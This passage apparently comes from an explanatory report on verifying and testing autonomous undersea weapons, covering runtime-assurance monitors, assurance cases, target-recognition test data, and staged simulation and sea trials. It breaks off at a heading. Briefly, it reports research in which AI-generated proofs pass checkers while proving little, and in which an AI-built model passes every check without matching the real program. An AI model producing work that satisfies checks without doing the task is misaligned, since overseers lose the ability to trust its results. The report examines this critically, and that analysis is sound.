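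The model checker's counterexample reached the forbidden zone by the eleventh time step. The methods all showed the robots breaking the rule, but differed on how often. The detailed simulation understated the time that real robots spent in the zone, and the simple simulation understated it further. In the formal model built from the simple simulation, a robot was in the zone at 14 of 200 sampled moments, compared with 46 for the detailed one. The number of runs was very uneven, so the exact ratios don't mean much.

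The formal model also depended on the two simulators, because the researchers filled it with simulator data, averaged over all the runs and sorted into bands. It could therefore hardly reveal behaviour that the simulators had never produced. The detailed simulator ran the same control code as the real robots. The simple simulator assumed that robots always recognised objects correctly.

Seeing real robots break a rule is enough to show that they can break it. But if every method had found that the robots kept the rule, the agreement would have been weaker evidence than four independent results, because the methods shared code, data and assumptions. Even the physical measurements were incomplete, because the cameras sometimes lost track of the robots. The best-recorded robot was visible for only about 90 per cent of the time.

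Building the formal model showed that the robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than doing their work. It also led the verification engineers to notice that the simple simulator had no separate state for dropping off an item, so the designers added one.

### Runtime assurance

If software is too complex to prove correct, engineers can put something simpler in charge of it. Runtime assurance pairs the complex controller with a trusted monitor and a basic backup controller. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots this way, has a decision module that checks the system at fixed intervals. On an underwater vehicle, the process might run like this:

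1. The complex controller chooses a course and speed.
2. The monitor reads the vehicle's estimated position, its speed and the time.
3. It works out everywhere the vehicle could be by the next check, whatever the complex controller does.
4. If the backup controller could keep the vehicle within its limits from all those places, the complex controller stays in charge. Otherwise the backup takes over.
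5. The monitor returns control only when the vehicle is well inside the limit, so that the two controllers don't keep swapping.

The monitor has to switch to the backup before the vehicle reaches the limit, while recovery is still possible. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that if the switch comes too late, inertia and delay may mean that the backup is bound to fail. *Certified Control* (2021), on self-driving cars, uses the term "recovery region" for the set of states from which the backup can always recover, and the switch happens at the edge of this region.

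This arrangement greatly reduces what engineers have to prove. They need to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, and can then change the complex controller without repeating that work. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically lagged the controllers by years or decades. The Department of Defense describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" and recommends it partly because it lets testers try riskier behaviour safely. It also recommends isolating safety-critical code from the rest. Without that isolation, a fault in the planner could corrupt the monitor that is supposed to catch it.

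*ACCESS* (2024) gives the example of an underwater maintenance vehicle in an enclosed pond. Its monitor, the Last Response Engine, slows the vehicle near obstacles and can steer it away from them. The vehicle is not allowed to operate autonomously close to the wall or just below the surface, where it might splash workers and equipment.

In the flight tests that the aviation paper describes, a safety pilot took over when the aircraft exceeded its limits. A UUV has nobody aboard, so its backup must be software, and designers have to decide which responses are safe. The safe response for the weapon is simply not to release it, but stopping, surfacing and turning back each carry risks for the vehicle.

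A monitor can also enforce only limits based on things it can measure, such as the time or whether the weapon is armed. It has no simple, trusted way to tell whether a contact is a hospital ship, because that is the problem the complex software is meant to solve. Runtime assurance therefore limits when and where a vehicle may attack much more reliably than what it may attack.

### How far from the edge must the monitor act?

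A vehicle is heading for the edge of its permitted area at 5 metres a second, about 10 knots. The monitor and the controls take 4 seconds to react, during which the vehicle covers 20 metres. It needs another 60 metres to stop, and its position estimate may be wrong by up to 200 metres. The monitor must therefore act when the estimated position is still 20 + 60 + 200 = 280 metres inside the limit.

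Position error accounts for most of this margin, and it keeps growing under water. At a drift of 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled, a vehicle moving at 5 metres a second adds 90 metres of error an hour, so the error reaches 200 metres after about 2.2 hours without a position fix. The table gives the margin for longer gaps between fixes, and how much of a permitted area measuring 10 by 10 kilometres the vehicle could still use.

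| Time since last position fix | Position error | Margin | Usable share of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 0 m | 80 m | 97% |
| 2.2 hours | 200 m | 280 m | 89% |
| 12 hours | 1,080 m | 1,160 m | 59% |
| 24 hours | 2,160 m | 2,240 m | 30% |
| 55 hours | 4,950 m | 5,030 m | None |

After a day, reaction and stopping make up less than 4 per cent of the margin. Halving the reaction time would cut the margin by 10 metres, while one good position fix would cut it by more than two kilometres. After 55 hours, the margin is larger than the 5 kilometres from the centre of the area to its nearest edge, so the monitor would have to act wherever the vehicle seemed to be. About half an hour later, the position error alone would exceed that distance, and the monitor could not confirm that the vehicle was in the area. The weapon would have to be safe by then, or earlier if the navy also allowed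 for the distance a torpedo runs after release.

The calculation uses 0.5 per cent as the maximum error. If it were only an average, the true error would often be larger, and a vehicle that seemed to keep to the margin would sometimes cross the line. Engineers have to measure the maximum at sea, in the currents and depths where the vehicle will work, because a proof can't supply it.

Stopping isn't necessarily safe either, because a vehicle drifts with the water when its motors stop. A one-knot current would carry it 280 metres in about nine minutes. The backup controller therefore has to steer the vehicle back towards the middle of its area, which takes power and a working rudder.

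### A proof covers the model

With all these methods, an engineer proves that a model obeys a rule, and the result applies to the real vehicle only as far as the model matches it. The Department of Defense accepts that formal verification may not suit parts of a system that involve complex interactions with the physical world. For a naval weapon, those interactions involve the sonar, the sea and the enemy.

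Software that learned to recognise ships from examples is even harder to verify, because nobody can write a formula for what a frigate sounds like. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small change in the input won't change the label, but not that the label is correct.

Designers can at least have the vehicle monitor for signs that the model no longer fits. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) tested this with a simulated UUV inspecting a pipeline. The researchers identified assumptions that were enough to guarantee safety and used monitors to estimate whether they still held. In some runs, a stuck fin limited how fast the vehicle could turn, which broke one of the assumptions. The safety proof was still mathematically correct, but it covered only a vehicle with working fins. Such monitors help only with assumptions that someone has written down.

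### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, little was proved about real software, mainly because proofs took so much expert work. Proving seL4 correct took experts years, though it is an operating-system core of only about 8,700 lines. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

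People can trust such a proof without trusting the AI, because a small, separate program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that if the AI "hallucinates" an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and makes the AI try again.

The results also apply to compiled code, the form that a processor runs. This answers the common objection that engineers proved something about a simplified model that differs from the real program. The scope is still limited. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 ways into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled processor and operating system. They show that the programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, but not that the programs compute the right answer.

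A proof that the software cannot crash would be very useful at sea. A vehicle has to decode acoustic messages that arrive damaged or that an enemy has forged, and a bad message that froze its computer could stop it from obeying the next order. The permission timer and the boundary check are also small enough to be good candidates for proof. Automated proofs would also help with software that changes often, because a computer can attempt them again overnight after an update, while sea trials may have to start again. No navy appears to have published proofs of this kind for an armed vehicle.

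AI does much less to ensure that people prove the right thing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced another team's method for generating verified programs, using an older Claude model on simple coding tasks. On one set of tasks, the checker accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. But only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separate specification, and 94.7 per cent contained no statement of what the result should be. The programs may still have been correct. The original method did not require such a statement, so a more capable AI would not close this gap unless someone changed the instructions.

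Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own stricter system, in which every accepted program had to be tied to a specification. On two other sets of tasks, 11 and 15 per cent of the accepted programs still failed hidden tests. Their example of how this can happen is a program that should find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. A naval equivalent would be a valid proof that a vehicle stays inside a polygon, when one corner of that polygon is in the wrong place.

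Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck in formal verification. They work for a company that sells it, so they have an interest in the claim, but their examples support it. In one, researchers asked Claude to model how a particular database program keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with the program. One easy safeguard is to run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results.

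Software companies that use these methods have had similar trouble. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes what a proof about a design can miss when the program departs from that design. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) had to explain after a bug came to light what engineers had and hadn't proved about the system, because the proofs covered only certain parts. Navies will face the same question of what has been proved whenever a contractor describes a vehicle's software as "verified".

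### Assurance cases and their weak points

No single proof or test can show that a vehicle is safe enough, so engineers combine proofs and tests in an assurance case. They start with a main claim, such as "this vehicle will not release a weapon outside its permitted area", and break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. They also explain why the smaller claims together establish the main one. The Department of Defense recommends this method and advises engineers to record "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and how they answered each one.

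The case for this claim might rest on three others. A model checker has confirmed that the software refuses to release a weapon when its estimated position is too close to the edge. Engineers have shown by proof and testing that the monitor and backup controller work. Sea trials support the claim that the position error stays below 200 metres.

Every claim has evidence, but the evidence for position error comes from trials in which the vehicle surfaced for a position fix every two hours. On the planned mission it will surface once a day, and at the drift rate in the boundary example, its error could reach 2,160 metres. Both proofs would still be valid, but the vehicle could attack from two kilometres outside its area. The two-hour interval may appear only in an appendix, while the diagram that senior officials see has a tick beside "position error".

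In a long argument, small doubts about each claim can also add up unnoticed. If a case depends on ten claims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent, assuming that errors are independent. A single percentage for confidence in the whole case would deserve a lot of suspicion. The Department of Defense acknowledges that overall confidence in an assurance case is hard to assess, especially where it depends on subjective judgments.

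The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, and may look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case that could have exposed the fire hazard but didn't. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case was full of errors, and that the people involved had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

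Assurance cases are still worth writing, because without one the assumption about position fixes might not be written down. They work better when someone outside the project has the time and authority to challenge them. It also helps to turn assumptions into limits that the vehicle can check for itself. Once the vehicle has left, it can't confirm that its position error stays below 200 metres, because it can't measure that error. A rule that the weapon becomes safe 2.2 hours after the last position fix needs only a clock and a record of that fix, and engineers can prove that the software obeys it.

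## How is target recognition tested?

A recogniser is software trained on examples to label sonar, radar or camera contacts. To test one, engineers run it on recordings of vessels they have already identified and count its mistakes. For a weapon, they also need to know how often it labels civilian and neutral vessels as targets, whether its confidence scores match how often it is right, and how it behaves on contacts unlike its training data. They can measure some of this for merchant ships, but the public datasets contain too few vessels to confirm the very low error rates that a weapon needs.

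### Four sets of data

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the American rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It divides the data into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Can developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The recogniser learns from it | Yes |
| Validation | Developers use it to adjust settings during development | Yes |
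| Test | Developers and testers both measure the finished recogniser on it | Yes |
| Independent test | Testers judge operational performance on it | No |

The independent set must share no examples with the other three sets. It must represent operational conditions, allow for faulty inputs, and include some examples unlike the training data.

Developers are not allowed to see this set because they could fit the recogniser to it, even unintentionally. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a recogniser, each right 90 per cent of the time, and scores them all on the same 500 recordings. If chance affects each score independently, the highest score will typically be about 92.5 per cent. The team will choose that version and report its score, which is about 2.5 points too high.

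Government testers can spoil the independent set in the same way. Each time developers revise the system in response to a reported result, they learn a little about the hidden data. The manual suggests letting the set grow over time, which helps if testers judge each new version mainly on recordings they haven't used before.

Keeping test recordings secret also doesn't help if they are of ships the recogniser was trained on. Researchers often divide recordings at random between training and testing, so one ship can appear in both, and the recogniser can score well by memorising individual ships. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues measured this effect in *UniqueShip* (2026), using civilian traffic off Canada's Pacific coast. The task was only to tell apart cargo ships, tankers, tugs, passenger ships and, in most of the tests, background noise. Once no ship appeared in both training and test data,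 accuracy fell from 89 to 42 per cent on one public dataset and from 71 to 59 per cent on another. A navy's recogniser may be far better than this one, but testing it on ships from its training data could inflate its score just as easily.

The manual's rule does not clearly prevent this, because two recordings of the same ferry on different days are arguably two instances. Testers should keep all recordings of a ship in one set, as Hashemi and colleagues recommend. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) instead divides one dataset by date, training the recogniser on earlier recordings and testing it on later ones. Almost 60 per cent of the test samples then come from ships that are new to the recogniser. This split is closer to real use, but testers should score new and familiar ships separately.

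### What the manual excludes

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers supply the correct label for each training example. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". Its publishers intend to add these when test procedures mature.

These exclusions could apply to much of an autonomous vehicle's software. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and engineers might use it to choose search routes or divide tasks. Generative AI includes models that describe an image in words. The manual could therefore cover a vehicle's recogniser but not its planner, even though the planner determines which contacts the recogniser examines. Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic testing of the whole weapon, but the manual has no procedure for testing the excluded software.

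The four datasets would not transfer easily to reinforcement learning, because the software's choices change what it encounters next. Testers therefore have no fixed list of inputs and right answers to withhold. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls the reward the natural measure of performance. But testers who score the software with the developer's reward will repeat any mistake in it, much as the Newport depth recorder repeated the Mark 14 torpedo's error. The guidebook leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

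### Why most alarms can be false

The guidebook gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999 per cent accurate but useless. Accuracy can be similarly misleading for a recogniser at sea, because most of the vessels it encounters are not targets.

Suppose 1 contact in 1,000 is a lawful target and the recogniser correctly classifies 99 per cent of both targets and other vessels. In 100,000 contacts, it would flag 99 of the 100 targets, but also 999 of the 99,900 other vessels. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be correct.

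Testers call this figure precision. Recall is the share of real targets that the recogniser finds, which here is 99 per cent. A test set with equal numbers of targets and other vessels would hide the problem, because the same recogniser would then have a precision of 99 per cent.

A navy could require a second vehicle to confirm an alarm before treating it as real. If the two vehicles' errors are independent, the second repeats only 1 per cent of the false alarms, and precision rises to about 91 per cent. But vehicles that share software and training data tend to make the same mistakes, a form of common-cause failure. The table assumes that, because of what the vehicles share, the second gives the same answer as the first in a set share of cases and judges independently in the rest.

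| Second vehicle | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Fully independent | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Repeats the first in 10% of cases | 98 | 109 | 47% |
| Repeats the first in 50% of cases | 99 | 504 | 16% |
| Always repeats the first | 99 | 999 | 9% |

Even if the second vehicle repeats the first vehicle's answer only a tenth of the time, most of the alarms they agree on are false. Testers therefore have to run both recognisers on the same contacts and count how often both are wrong about the same contact.

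Precision also depends on where the vehicle is. In water that a navy has closed to traffic, perhaps 1 contact in 10 is a target, and a single vehicle's precision is then about 92 per cent. Because no single precision figure applies to all waters, it is more useful for testers to report an error rate for each type of vessel, so that commanders can work out the precision for a particular area.

Separate rates for each type of vessel also reveal errors that an average hides. If ferries make up 5 per cent of traffic, an average false-alarm rate of 1 per cent could mean that the recogniser mistakes one ferry in five for a target and makes no other false alarms. Neutral warships may be even harder to distinguish from targets, because some belong to the same class as the enemy's.

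For 99 per cent of alarms to be correct when 1 contact in 1,000 is a target, the recogniser can flag only about 1 in 100,000 of the other vessels. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to run it on about 300,000 non-target vessels without a false alarm. UniqueShip, the largest open dataset of ship noise prepared for this kind of work, contains 4,218 vessels. If a recogniser flagged none of them, testers could conclude with the same confidence only that its false-alarm rate was no more than about 1 in 1,400. At that rate, about 42 per cent of its alarms could be false.

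Hashemi and colleagues found that a ship's individual characteristics predicted errors far better than its distance from the microphone did. Repeated samples of one ship are therefore not independent trials, so testers can't get enough trials by counting each of the dataset's nearly 2.5 million five-second samples as one.

### Confidence and unfamiliar contacts

Recognisers usually attach a confidence score to each label, and an operator on an acoustic link may see little more than the label and its score. To check the scores, testers group the labels by confidence. About 90 per cent of the labels given with about 90 per cent confidence should be correct. If only 70 per cent are, the recogniser is overconfident, and an operator who relies on its scores will approve attacks that the evidence doesn't justify.

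The same recogniser can pass this check ashore and fail it at sea if the share of targets among the vessels is different. Suppose its scores are accurate on a test set in which half the vessels are targets. A score of 99 per cent then means a 99 per cent chance that the vessel is a target. If only 1 contact in 1,000 at sea is a target, the same score means a chance of about 9 per cent. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the share of targets, but in a war they may have to guess it.

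Some contacts will be unlike anything in the training data. The safest response is usually to label them unknown, and engineers can add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs, which also needs testing. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested this kind of detection on radar images. For two of its models, between 66 and 94 per cent of one set of 1,345 images counted as outliers, although the models on average classified that set very well. An armed vehicle that held fire whenever such a detector flagged a contact would rarely be able to attack. The opposite failure is more dangerous, because a contact can look familiar and still get the wrong label. The study measures accuracy separately for flagged and unflagged images, and a navy's testers should do the same.

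A recogniser's accuracy can also decline after testing, as traffic, equipment or the enemy's behaviour changes. The Department of Defense calls this drift, and recommends comparing recent inputs with the training data to detect it. A vehicle out of contact for a week can store its inputs, but nobody can examine them until it returns.

### Scarce data and synthetic data

Undersea recordings are scarce because collecting them requires specialised equipment and repeated surveys, and people then have to label them. *Physics-informed simulation framework for realistic sonar image generation and statistical validation* (2026) describes large-scale collection as expensive, slow and operationally constrained. UniqueShip reduces the labelling work by taking its labels from AIS, so it covers only ships that were broadcasting.

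Publicly available military data are even scarcer. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems notes that adversaries conceal their capabilities and deliberately mislead observers, and that companies may withhold important data from government testers as proprietary. Recording new ships helps more than recording the same ships for longer. In the UniqueShip experiments, doubling the number of ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by about 1.

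Engineers fill some of the gaps with synthetic data, which they generate by computer or by altering real recordings. The US manual allows synthetic data even in the independent test set. Such data is useful for testing rare or dangerous situations, and far more combinations of conditions than anyone could record at sea. If a recogniser fails on a plausible synthetic example, engineers have good reason to investigate.

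Passing a test on synthetic data is weaker evidence than passing one on real data, because recognisers pick up statistical patterns that people may not notice and that a simulator may get wrong. According to the guidebook on AI-enabled systems, developers and operators usually don't know in advance which patterns will matter most. They can check that synthetic and real data are statistically similar, but data that match on one measure may differ on another.

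*Beyond Pixel Similarity* (Keen, Fraz and Berns, 2026) compared four methods of generating sonar images by running three object detectors, trained only on real sonar, on the generated images. For river sonar, one method's images were closest to real ones by all three pixel measures, but two of the three detectors did better on another method's images. No method was best for every detector and dataset. Testers therefore have to validate synthetic data for the particular recogniser and task. They also need to know whether a good score on generated images predicts a good score on real ones, which this experiment was not designed to show.

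It is safer to train on synthetic data and keep real data for the test. *Towards Scaling Marine Perception with Synthetic Data* (2026) does this with a detector for sea urchins, which were chosen partly because realistic 3D models of them are easy to find or make. An enemy's newest submarine is much harder to model accurately because outsiders lack the information. Synthetic data can't supply the missing 300,000 vessels either. A simulator could generate that many, but they would differ only in ways its programmers had thought of.

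### Tests that need no labels

Metamorphic testing can find faults without labelled data. The tester makes a small change that should not affect the answer, such as tilting a photograph by three degrees, and checks whether the answer stays the same.

*Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to civil robots that collect rubbish from the seabed. The team worked with DNV, a company that certifies ships. They tested two general-purpose models, BLIP and CLIP, on 30 underwater photographs that BLIP had classified correctly. BLIP lists and counts the animals, plants, objects and rubbish in a picture, while CLIP gives a confidence score for each category. BLIP is arguably the kind of generative model that the American manual excludes.

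The researchers altered the images in six ways: slight rotation, zooming, contrast adjustment, lower resolution, slanting and a small sideways shift. They compared random combinations with a guided search for the smallest changes that would alter the answer most. With random choices, a single change altered at least one of BLIP's counts in 38 per cent of attempts, and all six together did so in 59 per cent. With the guided search, a single change did so in 93 per cent.

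CLIP was steadier. A single change from the guided search shifted at least one of its confidence scores by 1 percentage point or more in 73 per cent of attempts, but almost never by 5 points. For CLIP, the guided search did significantly better than random choice on 16 of the 30 photographs and worse on one. For BLIP, it did better on 11 and worse on 7.

The guided search looks for failures, so these percentages are not error rates at sea. Some of BLIP's failures may also have been correct answers, because zooming in by up to 30 per cent can push a fish at the edge of the picture out of view, which should change the count. Zooming alone accounted for 38 per cent of the failures the search found in BLIP. Testers need to choose changes that leave the correct answer the same.

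Navies could use the method on unlabelled recordings, of which they presumably have many. It would reveal a recogniser that changes its label when the background noise rises slightly. Testers would still need recordings of ships they have identified to detect a recogniser that consistently labels a certain ferry as a warship.

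## How are simulation and sea trials combined?

Testers use simulation to test a vehicle's software in far more situations than they could arrange at sea, then run a few sea trials to check whether the simulator was right. They begin with software alone and add real equipment in stages, so most faults appear before the vehicle carries a weapon.

### What a simulator can stand in for

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems divides the work of an undersea vehicle into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. The sonar turns sound into data. Software then identifies and locates the source of the sound and chooses a response, such as following it. The rudder and motors carry out that choice. Engineers can test the middle two stages thoroughly without going to sea, because they happen entirely inside a computer. The first and last stages depend on the sea,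 which a simulator can only imitate.

Faults can also arise between stages. If the sonar's clock records each echo 0.1 seconds late, the software places the object 75 metres too far away and plans a route around the wrong spot. The planner itself works correctly, so it would pass any test in which engineers gave it accurate positions. The guidebook warns that small delays or errors in one stage can grow into serious problems in the next, and that tests with ideal inputs make a system look better than it is.

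### Seven steps from software to live fire

Under the guidebook, test teams choose their own sequence, starting with single components, then whole vehicles, then groups. A sensible order for an armed naval vehicle has seven steps.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | What should block the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pure simulation | Bad decisions and conflicting rules | Anything the simulator's programmers left out | A simulated attack without valid permission |
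| 2. Real computers, simulated sensors | Late decisions, full memory, crashes | Faults in the real sensors, hull or motors | A missed deadline under the heaviest load |
| 3. Unarmed stand-in vehicle | How the software copes with real water and noise | How the final vehicle moves and hears | A stop order that the vehicle receives but doesn't obey |
| 4. One real vehicle at sea | Its true position error, and interference between its parts | Faults that need a second vehicle | A position error larger than the safety margin allows |
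| 5. Several vehicles | Collisions, duplicated tasks, orders that reach only some members | Faults in the release equipment | A member that continues a mock attack after a cancellation |
| 6. Inert weapons | Faults between the software's command and the physical release | Faults in the live parts that the inert weapon lacks | Any release outside the limits, however harmless |
| 7. Live fire | Whether the complete weapon and its safety devices work | Rare errors, because navies fire few shots | Before deployment: any result that engineers can't explain |

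Simulation can cover far more missions than sea trials can. A simulator running 100 times faster than real time finishes an eight-hour mission in about five minutes, so 1,000 computers could complete some 300,000 missions a day. The guidebook mentions covering trillions of scenarios, but a trillion full missions would take these computers about 9,000 years. Trillions are realistic only if each scenario is a very short fragment of a mission, and fragments can miss faults that build up over hours, such as drift in the vehicle's estimated position. Some decision software works properly only in real time, which would cut the total to 3,000 missions a day.

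Testers don't need to repeat every simulated case at sea. The guidebook advises dropping cases in which the software almost always succeeds or almost always fails, since another result would add little. If a simulated recogniser is reliable at two kilometres and useless at four, sea trials at around three will be the most informative. Automated search tools can find such boundaries by looking for where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour.

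In the second step, engineers run the same software on the vehicle's own computer and feed it simulated sensor data in real time. The test should run at the heaviest load and for the full length of a mission, because a program that slowly fills its memory may not fail until the third day. This step can catch, while the vehicle is still ashore, the kind of fault seen in the small vessels on the Charles River, whose computers fell behind when they had to avoid six or more others.

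Testing first on a stand-in vehicle makes early mistakes at sea less costly. In the guidebook's aviation example, developers can move from a foam hobby aircraft to a small drone, then to a modified fighter, before the final aircraft. A navy might start with a small survey UUV. Its motor would be quieter than the final vehicle's, though, so good acoustic reception on the stand-in would be weak evidence of good reception on the weapon.

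New faults appear on the real vehicle because its parts affect one another. In the guidebook's example, an acoustic communications array interferes with a sonar. Testers also need a reliable way to stop the vehicle. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, expect permission for such trials to depend on the system's whole development history and a "kill switch". They add that the switch may rely on monitoring software, which competes with the mission software for power and computing time. Testers should therefore try the switch when the computer is busiest.

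Tests with several vehicles should begin with two in a closed area. Some faults can appear only with more vehicles, because a group can't split into two working halves until it has at least four members. According to the guidebook, even careful integration tests may not expose every emergent behaviour, since some may appear only in complex, realistic conditions.

Inert weapons let testers treat every wrong release as a real one without hurting anybody. They can't replace live fire, because a dummy torpedo would not have revealed the faults in the Mark 14's magnetic exploder. But a few live shots can't establish a low error rate, so the evidence about wrong attacks has to come mostly from earlier steps.

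Testers also have to return to simulation after more realistic trials. According to the guidebook, when a realistic trial contradicts a large batch of simulations, the simulator usually contains a wrong assumption or model. If a vehicle's position drifts by 0.8 per cent of the distance travelled, but the simulator used 0.5 per cent, engineers have to correct the figure and rerun every simulated test that depended on it.

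### Real vehicles, simulated ships

Testers can combine simulation with sea trials. The US military calls this live, virtual and constructive testing. "Live" means real equipment, "virtual" means real people operating simulated equipment, and "constructive" means simulated people operating simulated equipment.

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing requires testers to combine real and simulated elements so that they can safely explore failures and damaged or degraded states. For example, a real UUV might operate in an empty test range while a computer adds the sonar signals of a ferry and a hospital ship. An officer ashore commands a simulated warship, and five simulated UUVs exchange messages with the real one. Testers can then announce a ceasefire, block the order cancelling the attack and see what the real UUV does.

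Combining simulation with sea trials can hide faults if engineers join the two badly. If they feed the vehicle's software a simulated ferry that is already labelled as a ferry, they haven't tested the sonar or the recogniser. If they place the ferry relative to the vehicle's own estimate of its position, the test can't reveal navigation error, because the ferry moves with the error. They need to place it using an independent measurement of the vehicle's true position. The manual requires testers to check how faithfully the combined environment represents the system and its surroundings, and to record every change to the hardware and software behind it.

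### Looking for trouble on purpose

Before a vehicle goes to sea, engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis to work out which commands could be dangerous. They start with the losses people want to avoid, map who or what controls each part of the system, and then ask how each command could cause harm.

An order to surface shows how this works. It could be dangerous if:

- nobody gives it when the vehicle is losing power
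- someone gives it when a ferry is overhead
- it comes too late, when the battery can no longer lift the vehicle
- it ends too soon, before the vehicle reaches the surface

The engineers then look for causes, such as an operator's display that omits the ferry, and change the design or the test plan.

The guidebook describes how a team applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the aircraft had been through its mandatory safety reviews. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. One concern was that the manoeuvre for handing control back to a person might be unsafe. This is good evidence that standard reviews can miss problems, but it is a single case, and nobody can tell how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident. The method doesn't give probabilities, and its results depend heavily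 on the people who use it.

In adversarial testing, people or software play the enemy and search for inputs that make the system fail. They might jam a link just as permission is due for renewal, replay an old order, or shift the vehicle's satellite-derived position a few metres at a time. In failure-path testing, testers send damaged messages, fill the memory or disconnect a sensor, and check that the vehicle recovers or shuts down safely. Each fault they find should become a permanent test for later versions.

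Tate and Sparrow suggest treating a system as dependable to the extent that people have tried as hard as possible to prove it isn't, and failed. This is a better standard than a single final test, but a lazy team will also fail to find faults. One way to check the team is to plant 20 known faults in a test copy and count how many it finds. If it finds only eight, a clean report on the real software is weak evidence that the software is dependable.

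### Recording why the vehicle did it

A vehicle can pass a test for the wrong reason. It might spare a simulated hospital ship because it recognised the ship, or because its sonar never detected it. An observer would see the same result in both cases, but a vehicle that missed the ship could attack the next hospital ship it does detect.

To distinguish these cases, engineers record what the sonar detected, how the software labeled the contact, which responses it considered and why it chose one. The guidebook calls this cognitive instrumentation. It helps engineers trace a failure to a coding error, poor training data, an unsuitable algorithm or a faulty sensor, each of which needs a different repair. With a neural network, the records may show which label it produced but not why.

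Recording also uses power and computing time, so a vehicle may behave differently with a recorder than without one. Tate and Sparrow point out that this effect is hardest to avoid on small platforms, and that companies may resist opening their software to government instruments. A navy should settle access to the software in the contract. The simplest way to keep the tested and deployed vehicles alike is to leave the recorder running in service.

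### Fifteen runs or 59,049?

Conditions such as sea state, depth, traffic, background noise and battery level might affect a vehicle. Ten such conditions, each with a low, medium and high setting, give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Testing them all at one an hour would take nearly seven years.

Testers can save most of that time by covering every pair of settings instead. The ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with nine possible combinations of settings, for a total of 405. Every run sets all ten conditions, so it covers 45 of the 405. Nine runs would be enough if no combination were repeated, but some repetition is unavoidable, so a practical design needs about fifteen.

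*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives evidence in favour of this shortcut. It cites studies from 1999 to 2004 which found that one or two factors caused most software failures. But many failures appeared only when three or more conditions held at once. In a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe, single values caused roughly 40 per cent of failures and pairs of values caused another 30 per cent. A pairwise test could catch the remaining 30 per cent or so only by luck.

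For example, a stop order might fail only when the sea is rough, the vehicle is turning hard and its battery is low. A pairwise design tests every pair of these conditions together, but not necessarily all three. Any three conditions have 27 possible combinations of settings, and fifteen runs can cover at most fifteen of them, so at least 44 per cent of three-way combinations go untested.

NIST's *Combinatorial testing* reports no failures that depended on more than six factors, and describes tests that cover every five-way or six-way combination as "effectively exhaustive". With three settings per factor, five-way coverage takes at least 243 runs and six-way coverage at least 729, and usually many more. A simulator can easily complete that many. At sea, 729 runs at one a day would take two years, plus any time spent waiting for the right weather.

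However, "effectively exhaustive" is too strong a description for an autonomous weapon, because testers would need to have listed the conditions that matter and chosen revealing settings for each. Tate and Sparrow argue that engineers generally don't know beforehand which inputs will matter to autonomous software, or where its performance will change abruptly. For example, a recogniser may depend on a detail of a sound that nobody thought to list.

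Each added vehicle multiplies the number of combinations of conditions. Suppose four of the ten conditions, such as sea state and traffic, are common to the whole group, while the other six, such as battery level and link quality, differ for each vehicle. A group of six vehicles then has 40 conditions and about 12 billion billion combinations. A pairwise design would still need fewer than thirty runs, which makes the task look easier than it is.

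Faults that occur only in groups often involve more than two conditions. Two vehicles might attack the same ship only if one has old data, another has lost a message, a third is out of range and the target has just turned. The number of possible combinations of four conditions rises from about 17,000 for one vehicle to 7.4 million for six. Timing adds more cases, since six messages can arrive in 720 orders.

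### Checking the simulator against the sea

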